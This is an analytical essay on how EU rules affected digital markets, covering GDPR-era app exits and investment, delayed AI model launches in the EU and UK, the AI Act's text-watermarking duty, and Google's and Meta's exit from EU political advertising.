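| 29.7% of apps that requested sensitive data left within a quarter, against 15.6% of other apps | These apps had the most to change | Google was removing apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy |
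| Apps that left had received fewer updates | Developers would not pay to adapt neglected apps | Google was removing outdated apps |
| 42.1% of apps by EU developers left within a year, against 37.7% to 50% in six distant countries | The law affected developers everywhere | Google's policies applied everywhere |
| Apps missing from the German store were missing elsewhere too | Developers deleted apps worldwide | Google deleted apps worldwide |

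The comparison between countries is the hardest finding to reconcile with the GDPR explanation. Exit was about as high among EU developers as among those elsewhere. It should have been clearly higher, because although the law covers Indian developers with European users, many Indian or Japanese apps have few or none. The worldwide disappearances are also odd, because Google lets developers choose the countries where they offer an app. An Indian developer who feared the GDPR could have withdrawn from Europe and kept their users elsewhere. Kollnig and Binns add that Europe produced less than 18 percent of the Play Store's revenue, which they offer as a reason to doubt that the law could have had such a large effect. The figure also makes geoblocking seem the sensible response for most developers outside Europe.

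Their explanation has gaps. They have no figure for how many apps Google removed in 2018. They say that Google announced a minimum technical standard in December 2017 and removed apps that missed the deadline, but the headline of one article they cite describes a requirement for "New and Updated Apps", and another source they cite dates it to late 2018. A rule like that would not have removed half a million neglected apps in spring. They also mention a purge of apps without privacy policies, which Google announced in February 2017, and infer that it happened in 2018 because the total did not fall in 2017. Janßen and colleagues had already noted that Google's deadline for adding a policy was March 2017, more than a year before the GDPR. Settling the matter would require Google's removal records.

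Apple's App Store is a partial check, because the GDPR applied there too but Google's policies did not. Kollnig and Binns found no surge in apps leaving the store. The number of apps was flat between the first and second quarters of 2018, then fell from 2.03 million to 1.96 million in the third. The store shrank by about a tenth over the quarters after the GDPR, but it had already shrunk by 8 percent before it. But Janßen and colleagues found that the number of *new* apps halved in both stores, from about 200,000 a quarter in mid-2017 to about 100,000 in late 2018.

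These findings are compatible. Losing 100,000 new apps a quarter would reduce a store of two million by about 5 percent a quarter, so fewer launches could explain most of Apple's later decline without a surge in exits. Apple's figures are therefore evidence for the claim about entry and against the claim about exit.

In the Technology Policy Institute interview, a month after the objections, Waldfogel accepted that Google's clean-up caused some of the earlier departures, but argued that the fall in launches was what mattered. Waldfogel also said that Apple's store had seen exits as well as fewer launches, and that this made the GDPR a likelier cause than anything Google did. However, Waldfogel called the Apple data "fragmentary", and the paper reports only launches for Apple.

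Even the fall in launches may have other causes. A maturing market would reduce launches in both stores. Developers hardly mentioned the GDPR in online forums until early 2018, so any decline in the second half of 2017 probably had little to do with it. Kollnig and Binns also note that in June 2018 Google changed how it recommended apps, which could have made new apps harder to find for researchers who relied on those recommendations. The change can't explain the Apple figures, which came from a different firm.

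Estimates of how many apps developers launch vary widely. Janßen and colleagues cite AppBrain's figure of about 60,000 new Play Store apps a quarter in 2020. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports a count by the analytics firm 42matters of 114,800 a month in the same year, nearly six times the rate. Without a matching count for 2017, these figures don't show whether launches recovered, and they differ so much that any precise percentage based on them would be unreliable.

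The paper has not changed in response, and the National Bureau of Economic Research still lists it as a working paper from 2022. Despite the objections, its headline number spread quickly. ITIF (2022), a technology think tank in Washington, made it the "fact of the week" ten days after Kollnig and Binns published their objections.

The GDPR probably drove out far fewer than the claimed third of all apps. It is more plausible that the law discouraged new apps, perhaps cutting their number by about half at most. Even if the law were responsible for every missing app, it would have fallen well short of a de facto ban, since about 1.9 million apps remained available and developers kept adding tens of thousands each quarter.

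### Finding a comparison for a worldwide law

Most economists who study a new law use a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much something changed for people the law covers, then subtract the change over the same period for people it doesn't cover. The second group's change shows what would have happened to the first group without the law, as long as the two groups were on similar paths and the law didn't affect the second.

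The GDPR makes that second condition hard to meet. It covers foreign companies with European customers, and many companies extended their new privacy practices to everyone. According to the review *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), websites aimed at people outside the EU also cut their connections to third-party technology companies after the law took effect.

The GDPR's effect on American activity can bias a comparison between Europe and America in either direction. Suppose the GDPR reduces some activity in Europe by 10 percent. If American firms also comply and their activity falls by 4 percent, the comparison gives an effect of 6 percent. But if activity moves from Europe to America and raises the American figure by 4 percent, the comparison gives an effect of 14 percent.

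Johnson describes several ways around the problem. Some researchers use the same companies a year earlier as the comparison, which removes seasonal swings but assumes that one year would have resembled the next without the law. Others compare firms that sell a lot to Europe with firms that sell little. A third option is to look only at the days or weeks around the deadline and attribute any sudden jump to the law. This works well if the data are collected often and nothing else happened at the time. It would not have helped with the Play Store, where Google may have been deleting apps in the same months, and it can't measure slow effects such as a loss of new products over time.

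The effects of Apple's 2021 restriction on tracking were much easier to isolate than those of the GDPR. In *Did Apple’s App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2024) studied apps that were available in both Apple's and Google's stores. The restriction applied only in Apple's store, so they could use the Google version of each app to estimate what would have happened without it.

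Because enforcement was weak, the studies measure the effects of a milder GDPR than the one in the legal text. In one survey that Johnson cites, most firms admitted that they weren't compliant when the deadline arrived. Regulators criticised websites' use of advertising trackers for years but fined nobody in that industry until the end of 2020. If regulators had enforced every article from the first day, more firms might have left the market.

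### Investment and profits

Venture capital is a reasonable place to look for products that never launch, since a start-up without funding often has no product. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment deals in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world, and found that European start-ups got fewer deals and less money after May 2018. According to Johnson, the number of deals fell by 26 percent relative to the United States. ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) reported a fall of 18 percent, from an earlier version of the study.

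The decline was largest among companies that were new, depended on data or sold to consumers, which a privacy law should hurt most. An unrelated European slump is therefore a less likely cause. But investors reacted far less when the EU adopted the law in 2016 than when it took effect two years later. If they had pulled back only because they expected the GDPR to make some start-ups unprofitable, they should have done so as soon as they knew it was coming.

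A follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that investors were reacting to uncertainty. It separated investors by nationality, using deals from 2014 to 2019. EU deals led by Americans fell by 20.6 percent relative to deals in American start-ups. Those led by Europeans fell by an estimated 13 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Joint deals between American and European investors became about 37 percent more likely, mostly with Europeans leading.

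American investors seem to have found the GDPR hard to judge from a distance and either stayed at home or followed a local partner. If the law had ruined these start-ups' prospects, European investors would probably have pulled out too. Much was still uncertain in May 2018, because many large platforms announced how they would comply only around the deadline, and smaller companies depended on those decisions. Some of the measured fall may also be money that moved to the United States, which the comparison counts twice. That effect is probably small because the American venture market is so much larger.

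The evidence that the GDPR reduced profits has weakened over time. In 2022 Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente circulated a study of companies in 61 countries. Tech Monitor reported their estimate that the average affected company had lost 8.1 percent of its profits and 2.2 percent of its sales. The published version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), covered 276,638 companies in 31 countries outside the EU and compared those in industries that sell a lot to European consumers with those in industries that sell little. Across all sectors, it found no significant effect on profits or sales.

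Frey and Presidente did find an effect in information and communication technology, where companies in highly exposed industries had 2.1 percent lower profits. Sales didn't change, so the loss probably came from the cost of complying. The drop in profits was no longer statistically significant from 2019 onwards, and they decline to call the link causal. Amazon nevertheless repeats the older figures on a policy page, rounded to 8 and 2 percent.

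In the study, one-off expenses rose at the exposed technology companies, but ordinary operating expenses did not. Wage bills also rose, perhaps because the law requires some companies to appoint a data protection officer. One-off costs should deter newcomers more than established businesses that have already paid them, but the study can't test this directly. Its database contains mainly large, old companies, and a company that disappears from the data may still be in business.

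Koutroumpis and colleagues, whose results Johnson summarises, measured exit more directly in a British study. They obtained records of thousands of actions by the UK's data protection regulator and compared industries that received a lot of its attention with those that received little. In the more closely watched industries, 12 percent fewer firms entered and 13 percent more left. An industry that would have lost 100 firms a year would therefore lose about 113. Regulators may pay most attention to industries that are already in trouble, which could explain part of the difference. Still, an increase of this size is more believable than the sixfold jump in the Play Store, and it is far smaller than the disappearance of a market.

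### Data, websites and blocked readers

Companies can also keep their products and use less data. Demirer and colleagues studied customers of Microsoft's cloud service in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*. By the GDPR's second year, according to Johnson, European firms were storing 26 percent less data and using 15 percent less computing power than if they had followed the American trend. The researchers estimate that the law had the same effect as a 20 percent tax on data storage. The reductions grew over time, which suggests that these firms were still adjusting well after the deadline. Legislators wanted some of this reduction, since the GDPR requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need.

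Websites reacted faster but soon returned to their earlier practices. Most of them rely on outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services, and these vendors often collect personal data. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracks the vendors on more than 27,000 popular websites. One week after the deadline, websites used 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent.

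A small vendor could thus lose customers even if it complied fully, because a website reducing its legal risk would drop less familiar vendors first. But the overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, lasting only among advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely. Johnson and the other researchers hesitate to conclude that the GDPR stopped working, since the whole industry was growing and enforcement was weak. The rebound shows that a study can mislead if it ends a month after a law takes effect.

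Another difficulty is that the GDPR affects the records themselves. In a separate study that Johnson describes, websites using Adobe's measurement software recorded about 12 percent fewer visits, page views and sales after the law. Some of this drop came from people who stopped visiting, and some from people who still visited but refused to let the software record them. The researchers could only set limits on how much each group contributed.

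Johnson summarises the evidence on websites as a modest drop in advertising revenue and no apparent effect on the content they provided. Lefrere and colleagues examined websites' output to test the most pessimistic forecast, that publishers would lose advertising income and produce less. As with vendors, websites cut back on tracking in May 2018 but returned to earlier levels within a few months, so many publishers may never have faced the full cost of obeying the law.

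That result doesn't cover the American newspapers that blocked European readers in 2018. A newspaper can publish as many articles as before and refuse to show them in Europe, so a study of its output would find no change. Blocking cost these papers little. A regional paper in Ohio sells advertising to nearby shops and car dealers, who gain nothing from a reader in Lyon, and consulting a lawyer could cost more than its European visitors bring in. European readers could easily find American national news elsewhere, but the local paper may have been the only source on a small-town trial.

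## AI models delayed or withheld in the EU and UK

An AI developer that blocks European users gives up one of its largest markets, whereas an Ohio newspaper that does so loses almost nothing. The big AI companies should therefore usually launch in Europe, if sometimes late. Their release records fit this prediction, with about nine in ten of their models reaching the EU as soon as the United States. Data protection law appears to be the main reason for the exceptions.

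### What GovAI counted

In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a systematic count covering 375 releases of large language models (the kind behind chatbots) by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The paper compares each model's availability in the EU and the UK with its availability in the United States. If a model came later or never came, the paper uses public sources to identify the most likely main reason. A model that a company delayed everywhere doesn't count as a European delay, because the benchmark is the American release.

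On this measure, 11 percent of the four companies' 375 releases came late or not at all to the EU, and 7 percent to the UK. The researchers put the total at 68 cases, evidently counting a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both markets, since 11 percent of 375 is about 41 and 7 percent is about 26. With 375 releases and two markets, there were 750 possible launches, and about one in eleven was late or never happened.

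The researchers named regulation as the main cause, though not necessarily the only one, in 56 of the 68 cases. In nine others, the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The remaining three cases fall in neither group.

These percentages are a poor measure of how much Europeans lost, because a minor model counts as much as a flagship and a two-week delay counts as much as a permanent absence. The researchers also checked how long each market had to wait for the best model of the day, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ranking that combines many test results. The UK never had to wait for the top model, and the EU waited once, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024.

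The delay to Claude 3 Opus in the EU was only partial. European programmers could build it into their own software through its API from the first day, while the general public waited 71 days for Anthropic to open its web app to the EU. The model had the same training data either way, so a rule about training can't easily explain why only the web app was late. A likelier reason is the duties owed to people who type personal details into a chatbot, unless Anthropic wasn't ready to serve European consumers.

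Meta had the highest rate of delayed or withheld releases among the four companies, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK. It gave many of its models away, so it lost little direct revenue by withholding them, and it kept some out of the EU through licences that exclude users there. Its high rate fits the prediction that companies withdraw free products first. But Meta also wanted to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts, which brought it into open conflict with regulators, and this may explain the rate as much as its pricing does.

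Delays became rarer over time, and the researchers found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. They suggest two possible reasons: the companies have grown from research groups into businesses with compliance staff and more reason to sell everywhere, and regulators have clarified how data protection law applies to language models. Either change would reduce delays, so the count alone can't show how much each contributed.

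The zero figure also leaves out models that companies offered only to selected organisations, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber. A European bank outside such a programme cannot use the model, but the count does not include this as a delay. The researchers suggest that American security policy, which included export controls on two Anthropic models, may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation.

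### Data protection law and the AI Act

Among the regulatory cases, GovAI found that data protection law was the main barrier, especially its rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video seem to have had more trouble than text models, possibly because a face or voice often identifies someone.

The UK kept a close copy of the GDPR when it left the EU, yet companies delayed or withheld about 15 more releases in the EU than in the UK. The text of the law alone does not explain this gap. The researchers attribute it to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. That is plausible, but American companies also build their products in English first, so some of the gap may come from translation and testing in the EU's two dozen languages.

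GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed any release. The Act's duties on general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could still create barriers.

Still, those ten months are weak evidence that companies did not expect the new duties to make Europe unprofitable. If they had expected that, they would have had reason to hold back some models before enforcement began, but delays fell to zero. The evidence is weak because a company can launch a hosted model today and switch it off in one territory later.

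The researchers call their attributions of cause tentative. Public sources consist largely of what companies and regulators choose to disclose. A company that is late has an incentive to blame the law, but one that fears a lawsuit may prefer to say nothing about its legal doubts. Even if a third of the 56 attributions to regulation were wrong, regulation would remain the main cause in about 37 of the 68 cases, or just over half.

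The study's 11 percent delay rate covers four large American companies that can afford lawyers. Small developers should find compliance harder, so their delay rate could well be higher, but nobody has measured it. Many people also use AI through features in other products, and the study may miss delays to those features because it tracks models. In an article for the policy institute CEPA, Oona Lagercrantz described running the same Google search in Brussels and Washington at the same time. The Washington search returned an AI-written summary, and the Brussels search returned ten links.

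News coverage has somewhat overstated GovAI's findings. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* opens with the claim that data protection rules are "stalling AI adoption". GovAI measured when models became available, not how many people or businesses used them, and the 11 percent includes delays with no regulatory cause.

### ChatGPT, Bard, Meta AI and Apple Intelligence

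At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It argued that OpenAI had no legal ground for training on this data, told people too little about it, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later with a clearer privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about users' ages.

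OpenAI left Italy because of an order, not because it had decided that the country wasn't worth the cost. Its quick return suggests that meeting the conditions cost little. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and a Rome court overturned the fine in early 2026. According to ActuIA, a French AI news site, the court ruled on procedural grounds because the Garante had lost jurisdiction in February 2024, when Ireland's regulator became responsible for OpenAI. Three years after the block, it was still unsettled whether OpenAI had used the data lawfully.

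Google avoided an order of this kind by waiting. It opened its chatbot Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, to American and British users in March 2023 but left out the EU. In June, Ireland's Data Protection Commission complained that it had received too little information about privacy, and Google postponed an EU launch planned for that week. Google launched Bard in the EU in July, with more information and controls for users. The regulator's public objection explains only the last month of the almost four-month delay. Google may have held Bard back until June because it feared the GDPR, or because it wanted to try an experimental product on fewer people first.

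Meta AI, an assistant built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, took much longer. It launched in the United States in September 2023 and in the EU in March 2025. As Lagercrantz describes, Meta sent Europeans more than two billion notifications in May 2024, telling them that it would train on their public posts unless they filled in an objection form. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, arguing that Meta needed people's consent. The Irish regulator intervened, and Meta paused both the training and the launch.

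In December 2024, the EU's data protection authorities accepted in a joint opinion that a company could, under certain conditions, rely on its "legitimate interest" to train an AI model. Meta launched Meta AI in the EU three months later, as a text-only chatbot that it had not trained on EU users' data. The cost theory predicts both the timing and the reduced version. British users had received the assistant in October 2024, after Meta reached an understanding with the UK regulator.

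In June 2024, Apple said it would withhold Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features such as writing tools and summaries, from iPhones in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires it to let rival services work with the iPhone. Apple argued that opening these features to rivals would endanger users' privacy and security. The features came to American iPhones in October 2024 and to EU iPhones about five months later.

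The best evidence that the law mattered is that Mac users in the EU could use Apple Intelligence in English while iPhone owners waited. The Commission had designated the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad under the Act, but not that of the Mac. If Apple had been generally unready to launch in Europe, the Mac features would have been delayed too. But the update that ended the delay also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so most Europeans would have had to wait until then for the features in their own language, regardless of the law.

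In June 2026 Apple again delayed an AI product in Europe. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* announced that a rebuilt version of its voice assistant would not come to European iPhones and iPads with that year's software, though Mac and Vision Pro users would get it. Apple gave no release date. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission had rejected both a technical design for giving rival assistants access and a plan to phase the product in over 18 months. Apple's announcement came a week after GovAI's study period ended, and Apple was not in the study's sample, so a count of zero for early 2026 doesn't show that the delays are over.

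### Four ways to read a delay

The companies describe themselves as prudent. Lagercrantz reports that many European policymakers suspect them of slowing their launches to make a political point. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) also asked whether that year's delays had strategic reasons behind the legal ones.

A company can lobby cheaply by withholding a product that earns nothing by itself. Apple makes its money on the phone, so it probably lost few sales during the five months without AI writing tools. Meta campaigned openly while Europeans waited. In September 2024 it drafted a letter urging the EU to modernise the GDPR, and more than 50 companies signed it, including Ericsson and Spotify.

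Timing can help show whether a company delayed a launch out of legal caution or to press for a change in the law. A company that only wants legal clarity should launch soon after getting it, without holding out for the law to change. Google launched Bard within a month of its talks with the Irish regulator, and Meta launched its assistant three months after the regulators' opinion, although the GDPR had not changed in either case. Both delays therefore look mainly like caution, though a company can be unsure about the law and still use the delay to complain about it. Siri AI is harder to judge because Apple knows what the Commission wants but disputes whether it can safely provide it.

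Ordinary product delays are easy to mistake for delays caused by regulation. Companies launch products in stages everywhere, to save computing power or to find faults while there are few users. A commentary in Fortune (2025) listed Sora, Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's features as products hindered by Europe's laws. OpenAI's video generator Sora opened to EU and British users less than three months after its American launch. Legal checks, a shortage of chips or both could explain a delay that short.

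Lagercrantz raised another possible case, the delayed EU launch of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which can pick up emotion in a speaker's voice. She suggested that the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools made the feature's legality uncertain. But the ban doesn't cover ordinary private use, and OpenAI launched the feature in the EU in October 2024, months before the ban applied. That timing makes it less likely that concern about the Act caused the delay.

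Privacy and consumer groups argue that the law is working when a launch is delayed because a company has to fix its product first. Věra Jourová, who had led work on the GDPR and was then an EU commissioner, defended taking the time to make sure, even if a launch comes "one, two months, half a year later than somewhere else". A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on Europeans' posts. The court refused in May 2025, and Meta went ahead.

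This view and the companies' account agree on most of the facts but differ on whether the changes were worth the wait. Italians got a way to object to OpenAI's use of their data, and Europeans got more information about Bard. These are real but fairly modest gains for delays of one to four months. The case for waiting is stronger with Meta AI, where people gained time to object before Meta used years of their posts, though the delay was also longer. GovAI counted only the delays, so its figures can't show whether Europeans benefited overall.

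### Since enforcement began

By early December 2026, no developer seems to have publicly withheld a model from the EU because of the Commission's new powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, a step well short of a fine.

Some developers have apparently stayed without complying in full. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looked for the summaries of training data that developers must publish. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that the published summaries were very hard to find, and that the group came across those of Google, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral more or less by accident. The lack of departures is therefore weak evidence that compliance is cheap. Whether developers leave after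 the first large fine may be a better test.

### Marking AI text under Article 50

Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires machine-readable marks on AI output, led to a product change. About 190 organisations signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. According to GeekWire, 82 of them, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the part on marking.

Marking an image is fairly simple because its file can hold a signed note, but text loses any such note when someone copies and pastes it. Anthropic therefore puts a pattern into the words themselves, using a version of a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model writes one word at a time, and when several words would do equally well, it normally uses a random number to choose. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark replaces that number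 with one calculated from a secret key and the previous few words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

A detector needs many choices to identify marked text reliably. Suppose, to simplify, that ordinary text matches the key at 50 percent of these choices and marked text at 60 percent. Over 20 choices, marked text averages 12 matches, but ordinary text reaches 12 or more by chance about a quarter of the time. Over 500 choices, marked text averages 300 matches, and ordinary text reaches 300 or more only about once in 200,000 tries.

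One complaint is that Anthropic does more than the law requires. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Act exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, and that the Commission gives grammar correction as its example. Anthropic uses the same watermarking method for everything its model Claude writes.

| Question | The duty | Anthropic's practice |
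|---|---|---|
| Where? | Systems on the EU market, and output used in the EU | Worldwide |
| Light editing? | Exempt | Same method, but few word choices to carry the mark |
| Short passages? | No mark required by the code on free-form text under 200 tokens (word fragments) | Same method, but a weak signal |
| Older systems? | Marks by 2 December 2026 | Marks on models as old as Claude 3 Opus, less reliable at some settings |

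The 200-token threshold comes from *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* (Southern, 2026). So Anthropic formally went beyond the duty for editing and short texts, but the excess is smaller in practice. If someone asks Claude to correct only the commas, nearly every word is already determined, and Anthropic says the few corrections may leave too little to detect. A translation is different because Claude chooses every word.

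The law professor Lilian Edwards thinks the approach is reasonable. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026), she argues that the exemption makes a mark on edited text unnecessary but does not forbid it. Separating edited from generated text would be hard at Anthropic's scale, so marking both is a typical case of overcompliance.

Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it has no "durable way to scope it by region" yet. This scope is more surprising, since a company can normally confine a label to Europe, and switching the watermark off for American customers looks technically easy because it needs no retraining. The difficulty is probably knowing where the text will be used, which Anthropic doesn't need to know if it marks everything. An American firm may use Claude to answer customers in Spain, for example, and the Act also applies to providers outside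 the EU if people use the output inside it. The Act may therefore require some of the worldwide marking. Anthropic has said that it will keep looking at other approaches.

Extending the mark abroad is also a small burden for Anthropic, which reports that the mark has a negligible effect on speed and none on price. Google DeepMind tested its own version on part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anthropic also added marks to models that predate the rule, when it could have retired them. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists among them Claude 3 Opus, which Europeans once waited 71 days to use on the web. For six older models, the mark may fail if a customer changes the settings that control how varied the text is.

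So far, the burden has fallen mostly on users, who worry about their reputations. Edwards describes small businesses and novelists who write their own text, have Claude polish it, and fear that the resulting watermark will make readers think a machine wrote it. One developer released a tool that he says removes the watermark. Anthropic warns that a detected watermark shows only that Claude may have processed a text, but a publisher could still treat it as proof that Claude wrote a novel.

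Other companies have so far changed their products differently. OpenAI's efforts in August focused on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Google had, according to Edwards, been watermarking text in a similar way for nearly three years and drew far fewer complaints.

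## Disclosure and consent rules that ended services

Anthropic could obey the AI Act's marking rule cheaply enough to apply it worldwide. By contrast, Google and Meta responded to an EU disclosure law on political advertising by ending political ad sales throughout the EU shortly before the law applied in October 2025. Similar American laws have had effects ranging from a partial boycott of Congolese minerals to almost nothing.

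### The EU's political advertising law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers adverts by or for political actors, such as parties and candidates, unless the adverts are purely private or commercial. It also covers adverts by anyone else that are "liable and designed to influence" an election, voting behaviour or a legislative or regulatory process, down to the local level. A charity's advert urging a town council to ban cars from the centre would probably count.

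The regulation has three main sets of duties:

- Each political advert needs a label that identifies it as political and names its sponsor. A linked notice must state how much the sponsor spent, where the money came from and which election or law the advert concerns.
- Publishers must keep these notices for seven years. The largest platforms must also put every political advert in a public archive and connect it to a central EU one.
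- A platform may use personal data to decide who sees a political advert only if it collected the data from that person and got their explicit consent, separately, for political advertising. Even with consent, it may not use profiles based on sensitive data such as religion or political opinions.

Fines for breaking the labelling and archive rules can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Fines for breaking the consent rule are capped at 4 percent under the GDPR.

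Google announced its withdrawal from EU political advertising eleven months before the deadline. Kroeber-Riel (2024), in *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, gave three reasons: the definition of political advertising was so broad that Google could not reliably identify such adverts at scale, there was no dependable data on local elections across the 27 countries, and key technical guidance might arrive only months before the deadline.

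Google was right to worry about the guidance. The Commission published its guidelines on 8 October 2025, two days before the law applied, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force*. Google had left the market two weeks earlier, and Meta two days earlier.

The complaint about the definition is weaker. Under the regulation, sponsors must declare whether their adverts are political, and they are responsible for the accuracy of those declarations. Platforms must demand a correction when a declaration is manifestly wrong. Google would therefore not have had to classify every advert itself, though it would still have needed some way to detect manifestly wrong declarations.

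Meta objected mainly to the limits on targeting. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), it described an "impossible choice" between leaving and offering a product that "doesn't work for advertisers or users", with no guarantee that regulators would accept it. Who Targets Me, a group that tracks political adverts, explained the likely reasoning in *Meta and Google's Ad Ban Upends Political Campaigning in Europe* (2025). Meta could not be sure that its advertising system was free of sensitive data. It also did not want to ask a few hundred million Europeans for permission to show them political adverts, and many would presumably have refused.

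Neither company had much revenue to lose. German parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on online adverts in the three months before the 2025 federal election. Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, so the maximum fine of 6 percent would have come to nearly $10 billion. If political adverts earned Meta a margin of $100 million a year in the EU, a 1 percent yearly chance of that fine would have meant an expected loss as large as the margin. Because the fine is based on the whole company's revenue, a very large company can have reason to drop a minor product even when a fine is unlikely.

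Who Targets Me adds that no company lawyer would risk a Lithuanian, Latvian or Luxembourgish regulator demanding billions over some misclassified adverts. That fear seems exaggerated, because the regulation gives the lead to the country where a company has its main establishment. For both Google and Meta that country is Ireland, and other countries' regulators must ask the Irish authorities to act.

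### Could they have sold untargeted adverts?

Critics reply that the firms could have shown the same advert to everybody, or placed it next to videos on a particular subject, without asking anyone's permission. The consent rule applies only when a platform uses personal data to target or deliver an advert. In VoxPublic's *Open letter to Meta and Google*, civil society groups argued that Google could still play a constructive role if it restricted targeting further.

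Campaigns would have lost less than one might expect. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025), from a Dutch research programme on algorithms, draws on targeting data from more than 113 elections. In the median election, only about 7 percent of spending went on adverts with three or more targeting criteria. Advertisers most often used a single criterion, typically location.

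Even an advert without targeting criteria goes through a delivery system that predicts which users will respond to it, and the consent rule covers that system too. Meta would have needed a second system that didn't use its data about users. Platforms also usually infer location from personal data, and without location, a candidate for mayor of a small town would have to pay to reach people who can't vote there.

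Google had already restricted targeting for election adverts, so offering a less targeted product would have been a smaller change for it, but would not have resolved its stated objections. An untargeted political advert still needs a label, a notice and a place in the archive, so Google would still have had to recognise it as political. For the same reason, a law limited to transparency might have satisfied Meta but not Google, so Who Targets Me may be wrong to believe that such a law would have kept both companies in the market.

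So the law left a legal way to sell political adverts, but neither company thought selling them that way was worth the trouble. Their behaviour supports this reading. If uncertainty had been the main obstacle, they should have returned soon after the guidelines appeared, but they were still out almost a year later, in September 2026. Who Targets Me doubted in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) that they would return even if the EU amended the law. Google had also left political advertising in France, Canada and Brazil when it could not immediately meet new rules there.

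### Adverts that stayed and archives that closed

Political adverts continued to run on Facebook after Meta banned them. Political Capital, a Hungarian research institute, searched Meta's advert library before Hungary's parliamentary election of April 2026. Lakmusz's *Despite Meta’s ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026) reports that 14 of the ruling party's 106 constituency candidates placed 181 adverts between 1 and 25 January. Meta classified 19 as political and took them down. The other 162, about 90 percent, ran without interruption. Many avoided party slogans and promoted opinion polls, local events or the government's cap on energy bills.

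In the districts of the four busiest advertisers, candidates from Tisza, the main opposition party, bought no adverts. If they were respecting the ban, it put them at a disadvantage.

Counts like this depend on when researchers make them, because Meta often classified adverts late. *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), by the European civil liberties group Liberties, covers 456 adverts run over six weeks by 20 pages linked to the ruling party. Meta had classified 31 percent of them as political by 13 February and 71 percent three days later. The January figure may therefore overstate how many adverts permanently escaped the ban, though a late removal hardly hurts a candidate whose advert has already reached its audience. The problem also extended beyond Hungary and the first few months. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue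 on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found Irish politicians still advertising.

Meta still faces some legal risk after leaving the market. A political advert that runs anyway has no label or notice, and Lakmusz points out that Meta, the advertiser or both may be breaking EU law. By January 2026, Hungary had not named an authority to enforce the regulation, so the risk there was small.

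The withdrawal also made political advertising harder to study. Google closed its seven-year archive of political adverts. According to Liberties' *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2025), Google also moved 60 to 70 percent of the past year's adverts by major Hungarian parties into other categories, including "Home & Garden". Meta merged its political archive into its general advert library, where adverts that Meta doesn't recognise as political carry no information on spending or targeting.

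The EU's central archive, which was supposed to provide better information, wasn't ready. It opened on 12 October 2026 as a voluntary pilot. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that publishers have no duty to use it until its official launch, for which no date has been set. For at least a year, the transparency law left the public with less information about adverts on the two platforms than it had before.

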